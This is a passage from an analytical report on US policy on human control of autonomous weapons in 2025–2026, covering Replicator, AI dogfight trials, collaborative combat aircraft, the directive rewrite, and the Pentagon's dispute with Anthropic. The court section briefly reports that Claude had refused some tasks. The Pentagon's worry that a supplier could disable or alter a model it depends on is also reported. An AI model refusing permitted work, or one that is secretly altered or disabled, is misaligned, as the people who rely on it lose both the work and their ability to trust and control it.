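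The best public figure therefore comes from one person and predates the August deadline by about two months. Even so, the Pentagon is unlikely to have met its goal on time. The first systems had arrived in May 2024, so to reach even 2,000, it would have had to receive more in the last two months than in the previous 13. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether the Pentagon met the goal on time or, if not, why.

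Late funding is the best-documented cause. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget nearly six months late. It passed no regular defence budget for 2025 and kept the Pentagon on a continuing resolution, which largely freezes spending at the previous year's levels. A separate law provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, but the president signed it only on 4 July 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, so drones ordered with that money could hardly have arrived in time.

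Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that their plan assumed a normal budget process, but they also write that the Pentagon had spent nearly five years under continuing resolutions since 2011, so a late budget was a predictable risk. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the acquisition system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules.

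Production problems may also have contributed. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600, reported shutdowns in early 2025 because of high winds and wildfires in southern California. Hicks and Sherman mention this cautiously because it affected only one of many suppliers.

Secrecy made all of this harder to check. Mike Gallagher, the chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee, opened a hearing in October 2023 by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work. Hicks wanted China to know the general aim and timetable but not the details, and her department briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Some members still found information hard to get, a complaint that DefenseScoop (2025) repeated just after the deadline passed. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether the chosen drones could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific or cope with the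 weather there, which delivering thousands on time would not have shown.

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator had moved to a group under Special Operations Command. In December, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific said Replicator was "alive" and that his forces were using its systems in exercises.

### What officials promised about control

At the launch, Hicks said that the systems would "empower our warfighters, not overpower or undercut their abilities", as quoted in Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems*. That description leaves open who approves an attack, and when. She also wanted the systems to keep working when their communications were "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied", according to the defence news site TWZ. A reconnaissance drone might store its pictures until it can send them,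 but an armed drone allowed to pick a new target while out of contact would be an autonomous weapon.

Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that other officials insisted humans would always be in control. Experts told him that faster data processing and direct communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially in swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was going through the review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

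Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who had studied how many drones one person can supervise, told Bajak that the Pentagon's AI was still mostly helping people understand the battlefield. "There's no AI running around on its own," she said. She was describing 2023, before the first Replicator deliveries, and her statement does not conflict with the experts' forecast.

### AI pilots against human ones

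The case for letting a combat aircraft manoeuvre by itself draws on DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. DARPA began with the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, because it is a hard problem with clear results. If pilots trusted software to fly the aircraft, they could concentrate on directing the wider battle.

In August 2020 eight teams entered AI programs in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest between F-16s armed only with guns. Heron Systems, a small company, trained the winning program through reinforcement learning, or trial and error over a very large number of practice fights. The program then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. The pilot changed tactics in the last one and survived longer.

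The conditions favoured the program. It received its opponent's exact position from the simulator, whereas a real aircraft has to estimate this from imperfect sensors. The program tended to attack head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces that pilots use to judge what their aircraft is doing. The fights began with one known enemy at close range, so neither side had to identify anyone.

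DARPA and the Air Force then began flight tests with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of the aircraft's software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any moment but did not need to during the dogfights.

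The flights showed that software can safely fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft, which the simulation could not establish. They provide no public evidence that it fights better than a pilot, because DARPA did not say who won and nobody fired a weapon. Neither set of tests included a human and an AI working as a team. The tests therefore support letting software fly the aircraft, but they neither support nor weaken Work's larger claim about human-machine teams.

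The research did feed into the aircraft the Air Force is buying. Shield AI acquired Heron Systems in 2021. It is now competing with Anduril and Collins Aerospace to be the main supplier of the software that will direct the first CCA on their missions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026).

### What the pilot commands and what the aircraft decides

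In October 2026 the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A, Anduril's CCA, in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level orders, and software aboard the uncrewed jet interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot did not need to steer the second aircraft. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the pilot kept the higher-level tactical decisions and that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the software.

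How much the pilot decides depends on the wording of those orders. "Fly 20 miles ahead and turn on your radar" leaves the aircraft to choose a route. "Attack that aircraft" also leaves it to choose an approach, but the pilot has selected the target. "Clear this sector" would let the software select targets, much like one of the six knobs Paul Kaminski once suggested to Work. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon could carry out the second order, but the third requires an autonomous one.

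The Air Force has ruled out the third kind of order, at least when it involves live weapons. In February 2026, as the aircraft began carrying inert missiles, officials said that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a later U.S. Air Force release, says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one, without limiting either statement to development and testing.

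This commitment is stricter than the directive, which would let officials approve an autonomous CCA after senior review. But it states only how the Air Force intends to run one programme, and a later chief of staff could change it without breaking any law. The promise also refers to a "human operator", who need not be the pilot flying alongside. In July 2026 the YFQ-44A carried out a live-fire strike on a simulated target beyond the line of sight, three months before the announced F-22 flight. The public statements do not specify how pilots and weapons officers on the ground might share the authority.

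The Air Force is also buying the mission software separately from the airframes. This makes poor software easier to replace, but an update could change how the uncrewed aircraft responds to the same order from a pilot. Pilots would then need to relearn how it is likely to behave, and testers would have to check the new version before anyone relied on it in combat.

### The programme in late 2026

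On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts to both competitors, General Atomics for the FQ-42 and Anduril for the FQ-44. (The "Y" in YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A marks a prototype.) The awards came four months ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Together the two companies are to build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

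By September the Air Force had expanded its plan to at least 500 CCA by 2032, along with 500 new drones to succeed its MQ-9 Reapers, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Stassis puts the eventual CCA fleet at 1,000, which may combine the CCA and the Reaper successors.

For fiscal year 2027 the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCA and another $150 million towards purchases in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. That one-year request is larger than Replicator's planned two-year budget. The budget documents did not say how many aircraft the money would buy, and Congress had not settled the 2027 defence budget by mid-November.

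The testing is less advanced than the contracts suggest. In September the FQ-42A was flying in formation with crewed fighters, but real teaming trials had not yet begun (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The October flight with the F-22 involved one uncrewed aircraft and no live weapons. By early December a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). These tests are useful steps towards a working aircraft, but they provide little evidence of how a pilot would manage several CCA while under attack, which is the situation the Air Force is buying them for.

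### Machines, radio links and time

| | Replicator | Collaborative combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per human | No published ratio; the software contracts aim at groups of hundreds or thousands | One in the October 2026 test |
| Radio link | Systems should keep working without one | A person needs one to authorise each weapon release |
| Time for a decision | Potentially many minutes for one loitering munition, far less per target in a large group | Perhaps two minutes or less in a fight between aircraft |

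A fighter pilot is likely to direct only a few CCA. In 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall used a planning figure of two for each of 500 crewed fighters. Even two may be demanding, because the pilot also has to fly a fighter and avoid being shot down, and the commanders in DARPA's swarm trials had to do neither. Replicator creates pressure for each operator to direct many more drones, because 3,000 drones need 3,000 operators on duty if each person directs one, but only 60 if each directs 50. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of personnel among its open questions about the programme.

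The Air Force's promise implies that if an enemy jams the radio link to a CCA, the aircraft may keep flying but must not fire, so jamming could disarm it. A short link between neighbouring aircraft is usually harder to jam than a satellite link across an ocean, which is an argument for giving the pilot flying alongside authority over its weapons. A Replicator drone that works without a link avoids this weakness, but nobody can correct or recall it.

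Air combat leaves people the least time to make decisions. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover 20 miles a minute. If the pilot learns of an enemy 40 miles ahead of the CCA, the CCA and the enemy will meet in two minutes, and the enemy may fire well before then. Two minutes is more time than the Patriot crew had in 2003 but less than the captain of the Vincennes had in 1988. At the speed of the X-62A's closest passes, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a person could not usefully approve each turn. Software in a CCA must therefore handle the manoeuvres, but a person may still have time to choose a target.

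A loitering munition gives its operator more time to decide. The Switchblade 600 can stay in the air for about 40 minutes, so an operator watching only one can study a vehicle, wait for civilians to leave, or call off the attack. Each additional munition the same operator has to watch reduces that advantage.

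## US rules on human control under revision, 2026

The Air Force has promised that a person will authorise every shot by its uncrewed jets, but that policy covers only the Air Force. Directive 3000.09, which covers all the services, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows officials to approve weapons that select their own targets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. When he gave the order, two Pentagon documents had already called for a larger role for AI, and the department was in court over whether a supplier could insist on stricter limits than the department's own.

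### An "AI-first" force

In a January memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The phrase covers software that sorts invoices as well as software that finds targets, and it doesn't specify who approves a strike. It is more likely to affect priorities, because an official who wants to delay a project for more testing now has to argue against the department's declared direction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI tools.

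In April the military revised its joint targeting manual, which deals directly with strikes, without announcing the change. The manual is unclassified but the public cannot read it, so outsiders rely on Bloomberg's report of 25 June, carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

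Those are two separate steps. In the first, a person on the loop could still stop an attack that software had begun. In the second, a completely autonomous system might leave nobody able to stop it. The manual predicts the first step and treats the second only as a possibility. Neither statement changes what Directive 3000.09 requires.

The drafters were uneasy about their own forecast, writing that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but they supplied none. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". The commander remains responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war, whatever tool the staff uses.

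The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes to the manual came from a process that lasted several years and drew on exercises and war games. If so, part of the work was done before the January memo, the war with Iran and Trump's return to office, and military planners' interest in autonomy does not depend on one administration.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, which he must then review every year. The update is meant to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and to fit the memorandum's other policies.

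Those policies have competing aims. One directs agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official who finds the directive's senior review slow could call it such a barrier. Another policy requires rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A section on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but doesn't mention the use of force. The memorandum never uses the words "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to criticize America's competitors for showing little regard for it.

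The definition of "controllability" could matter more than any of this. It means "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. A person who monitors and corrects is on the loop, so the definition suits the systems that the targeting manual foresees. A strict reading would also exclude some weapons that the 2023 directive allows. Nobody can monitor or correct a Harpy-type munition that has no radio link while it searches for radars. If such a munition used AI, the update would have to explain how it could be controllable, perhaps by relying on the words "as needed". The memorandum could therefore support either a tighter or a looser directive.

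The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) warned a week later that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. On the same day Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a single incident might lead an ally to withdraw US access to its bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June on whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger, how it would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support tools recommend the targets, and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm.

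Outside proposals for the update took different approaches. Tan wanted clearer limits and examples within the existing categories. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published in the week of the deadline, argued that better definitions could not solve the problem and that engineers should build human control into the machines. A tired crew cannot skip a built-in control. But a weapon that physically cannot fire without a person's approval is useless once an enemy has cut its link, so designers would still need a rule on which weapons must have the feature.

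Three months after the deadline, searches on 4 December 2026 found neither an updated directive nor an announcement of one. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update internally. Secrecy would be unusual, since the Pentagon published both earlier versions and contractors have to design weapons to meet the directive. However, the memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain related rules. Outsiders cannot sue over any delay, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 directive is still in force.

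### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the targeting manual in June, an unnamed Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement. The official's first claim also depends on which decision counts as "critical". A crew that sends a munition to hunt for any radar in a valley has been in the loop if the critical decision is to release the weapon, but not if it is to choose a particular radar.

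The second claim is harder to reconcile with weapons American forces already own. Patriot batteries and the Navy's Phalanx guns can select and engage incoming missiles by themselves. The official was probably thinking of newer software, such as the Maven Smart System, in which people make every formal decision to strike.

On that reading, the official's statement, the directive and the manual are compatible. The statement describes present practice, the directive sets out what officials may approve, and the manual predicts what forces will need later. Someone who hears only the statement is likely to mistake the practice for a rule, but the Pentagon could drop the practice without changing the directive. If the Pentagon wanted to make it a rule, the update would be the obvious place to do so.

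### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to get such a rule by contract. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the negotiations, given in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Bloomberg reported that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

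Both of Anthropic's limits went further than the government's rules. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after senior review. NSPM-11 later prohibited only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", while Anthropic's limit would also have covered lawful mass surveillance.

The talks collapsed in the winter. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designations stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged them in different courts, with opposite results.

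| Statute | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court, San Francisco | August: for Anthropic | Permanent injunction against the designation |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government wanted "to make a public example" of the company. She also found it invalid under the statute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

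The appeals court in Washington was interpreting a different law, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so a supplier's motives did not matter. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government version of Claude once it was in place, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times when Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that this reading could reach any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government says it needs.

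On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse based this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

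Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the designation that day on CNBC. He said that Anthropic's terms of service forbid using its software to manage a battlefield or develop weapons, and that the Pentagon's supply chain is full of weapons developers. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. The two uses he named cover far more of the Pentagon's work than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. He may have been describing the company's general terms, which would bind contractors who buy Claude commercially, while the petition describes what Anthropic offered the department itself. If the petition is accurate, that offer would have let the Pentagon use Claude for battle management.

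The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a private company. A commander who depends on a tool in wartime also needs to know that it will work even if its maker dislikes the order. "Fully autonomous" has no settled meaning, so a contract that used the term might leave a company's lawyers to decide whether a missile-defence system qualifies. NSPM-11 turns the Pentagon's argument into policy by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system the forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year.

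Anthropic's supporters can answer that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. A company that declines to sell its product for a particular use has not sabotaged anything, and its engineers may know better than the customer where the product fails. Blacklisting Anthropic also went much further than ending its contract. The Pentagon weakened its claim of danger by continuing to use Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. But this continued use can also support the Pentagon's case, because forces that cannot stop using a product in the middle of a war have good reason to worry about its supplier's veto.

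OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks failed. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends on what those rules require, and Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment but does not require a person to approve each strike. Anthropic wanted a limit that would apply even if the directive allowed such use.

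### Human judgment in the defence bill

Congress could bind future secretaries of defense, which neither a contract nor a directive can do. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The "responsibility" in the article's title is not equivalent to authority. A commander can bear responsibility for a strike by a weapon that selected its own target, as commanders already do under the law of war. Authority suggests that someone must be able to decide whether the strike happens, but even that could mean only the decision to launch the weapon.

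The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 12 June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill would also promote AI agents across the department and authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, so the committee was adding limits to a technology it wanted the forces to buy. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a provision in the House version that would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. These reports would help investigators after failures and might eventually supply the error rates missing from the public record on Maven.

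Kelly's provision will be difficult to enact. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on the bill, by 50 votes to 46, after Democrats, the party most likely to favour limits on autonomous weapons, objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put robust limits into the final text. In early December Defense Daily reported, in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, that it was still doubtful how much backing the bill would give the new command.

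Any bill that this Congress has not passed lapses when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Jack Reed and Adam Smith are in line to chair the armed services committees again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They could reintroduce the provision, but the president could veto it.

### Speed, jamming and rivals

The targeting manual's case for more autonomy begins with speed. If a strike on a mobile missile launcher takes 30 minutes and an officer spends three of them deciding whether to attack, removing the officer saves a tenth of the time. If software then cuts the other 27 minutes to three, the officer's decision takes up half the total time. The pressure to remove the officer therefore grows as the tools improve.

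But three minutes matter only if the target will move or fire in that time. Where the enemy's weapon arrives in seconds, as in missile defence, the directive already exempts defensive systems from senior review. For most other targets, software can save far more time by gathering information, as it did for analysts using Maven, than by making the decision. Speed is therefore a strong argument for the existing exemption but a weaker one for extending it.

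Jamming is a better argument, because more staff or faster software cannot overcome it. If an enemy cuts the link to a weapon that needs approval for each shot, the weapon cannot fire. Letting such weapons choose targets when they lose contact would keep them useful, and experience in Ukraine suggests that they would lose contact often. But the current directive already lets developers seek approval for weapons that do this. Gallego's warning also applies here, because an enemy able to jam a weapon's radio may also be able to deceive its sensors, and nobody could then call the weapon off.

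Trump's memorandum also argues that if China or Russia delegates more decisions to machines and this works, American forces that wait for a person could lose battles. Robert Work had the same worry in 2015. But the memorandum offers no evidence that autonomous weapons work, and a rival's decision to field them would not show that they do. The United States also fights from other countries' territory far more than its rivals do. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an ally's port, the United States could lose a base, and greater speed would not make up for the loss. These objections fail if autonomous forces prove much better in battle, because a government facing defeat will not keep a rule to please its allies.

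### A Ranger's case for human judgment

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues for leaving the decision to fire with people, drawing on a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a battle in the mountains of Khowst when intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos acknowledges that software able to combine the sensor reports and point out contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he objects to letting the software decide.

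Ramos's reason is that close combat on the ground depends on working out what people intend. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, wounded or planting a bomb. A soldier weighs behaviour and context, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it learned in training and produces a probability. He believes that more data and computing power will not close this gap, because the problem is a lack of understanding. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in well-organised airspace, where there is less to confuse them.

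One objection to Ramos's argument is that he made the mistake even with experienced troops, radios and several agreeing reports. A machine could shoot the wrong person less often than a frightened platoon does without understanding what a child is doing. On this view, the error rate matters, not whether computers "judge". Neither Ramos's essay nor any other published work on ground combat compares the two error rates. His claim that better technology cannot close the gap is also a prediction about systems that are improving quickly.

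Ramos has two answers. The first is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to remove the person until someone has measured the machine's error rate among civilians while an enemy tries to fool it. That justifies waiting, but not the permanent rule he wants. The second is about responsibility. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. If a machine had fired, an officer could still have accepted the blame for releasing it, but that officer would have made the decision earlier and with less information about who was on the ridge.

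He may concede too much about airspace. The Vincennes and the Patriot battery shot down civilian or friendly aircraft in the kind of setting he considers simpler for machines. There is no child beside the road in open sky, but a person or a computer still has to identify whose aircraft is on the screen.

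## Swarm buying in 2026 measured against the doctrine

In April 2026, the month the military revised its targeting manual, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $75 billion for drones and defences against them. "Manned-unmanned teaming is the future of combat," the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Robert Work had argued much the same for the Third Offset, which had $3.6 billion in its first budget request. But Work wanted experiments before large purchases. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered tens of thousands of attack drones while still testing software to coordinate drones and deciding which specialists would operate them.

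### Who is buying what

The largest request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over Replicator in late 2025. Its staff work with drone companies to test their aircraft and the "orchestration tools" that coordinate them. The military services will run many of the resulting programmes. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much.

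That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the request gathers work from across the department into one account. A Pentagon official said the money was for "all unmanned efforts" and that DAWG could take up to five years to spend it, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The department-wide request for drones and counter-drone weapons rose from $16.5 billion to about $75 billion, but the second figure also includes some munitions and the collaborative combat aircraft.

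Congress will probably provide much less. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the base budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass spending bills. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion. Senate appropriators objected to paying for core priorities with one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Defense Daily reported that Senator Mitch McConnell thought it "safe to conclude" that there would be no further reconciliation bill. Democrats also take control of Congress in January.

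Even $1 billion would more than quadruple DAWG's budget. The final sum for drones could also be higher, because the Senate committee added nearly $92 billion to the ordinary defence budget for priorities that include drones. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was prepared to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending.

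DroneXL (2026) describes DAWG as the buyer of larger, long-range drones. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. It has about $1.1 billion to spend over two years and chooses suppliers through four competitions called Gauntlets. The first ended in March 2026, and the Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones from the winners. In early June, Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reported that only 20,000 had been ordered because the third-placed company still had no contract. Less than two weeks later, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), an official release carried by Alaska Native News, gave the figure as 30,000, so the company may have received its contract in between.

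Deliveries started slowly, as they had under Replicator. By early June the companies had shipped about 3,000 drones, 2,400 of them from Neros. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, was still reporting delays in August. The Pentagon nevertheless planned to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The June release set a goal of more than 200,000 by 2027.

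In 2026 the Pentagon also offered a prize for software that turns spoken orders into commands for a swarm. With it, one operator could direct many drones without typing or drawing on a screen.

Around the start of July, Hegseth put these efforts under a new portfolio office for unmanned systems, which reports to Deputy Secretary Steven Feinberg. The office took over DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit and a task force, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). On 30 September, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom). Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare the command.

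Vincent (2026) obtained the one-page memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser set their deadlines (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They gave themselves until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander. The command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't legislate, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." They described the command's mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost.

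The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposes a rival version, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. It would have its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing, but less power over acquisition than Hegseth wants, according to National Law Review. Without waiting for either command, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October. He also told the service to speed up fielding of several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires" ("fires" are artillery and missile attacks), by fiscal year 2028. Each of the other services will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

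How much control people will have over the drones, which the organisation charts do not determine, depends on what orders the drones accept, who reviews those orders, how many trained people operate the drones, how much money goes to software and testing, and what a drone does when it loses contact.

### Authorising and stopping an attack

A contract could settle the basics of human control in one page. It would have to specify who may approve an attack and whether one approval covers a single target, a group or an area. It would also have to specify how quickly a drone must break off after an order to stop, and what happens if no order arrives.

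Published accounts of the Gauntlets concentrate on whether the drones work. Travis Metz, who manages the Drone Dominance Program, told senators in March, "We are not buying drones based on paper requirements." In the second competition, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August, a drone had to find, fix and finish a target, either 15 kilometres away or at close quarters. Companies repeated part of each run after dark and flew against electronic warfare and other defences. Judges considered field performance, military operators' opinions, and each company's manufacturing and supply chain, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*.

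Metz had good reason to prefer field trials, because Pentagon requirements can take years to write and a drone that meets them all may still fail in the rain. But a company that builds a better way to call off an attack gains nothing in such a trial unless the judges test for it. A contract or range-safety rule may still require an abort control that earns no points, so the judging criteria are weak evidence of what the drones can do.

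Most of these drones need no separate control for approving or stopping an attack. The first Gauntlet was for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot approves the attack by flying at the target and stops it by turning away. This works as long as the pilot can see the video and steer until impact.

Spoken commands to a swarm are harder to judge. Under Directive 3000.09, a swarm ordered to hit three trucks that a squad leader has seen at a bridge is semi-autonomous, but one ordered to hit any truck in the valley is autonomous. The two orders take equally long to say, and a tired person may give the broader one without noticing the difference.

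The software must also turn the words into coordinates, target types, and time and area limits. "The trucks by the bridge" might mean the three on the near bank or all seven in sight. The safest design would show the speaker its interpretation on a map and wait for confirmation. That might take five seconds per order, much less than the time spoken orders save, but a designer competing to build the fastest system would be tempted to leave it out. The directive, written for buttons and screens, requires controls that trained operators can understand, and a system that accepts ordinary speech needs some equivalent.

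### Senior review

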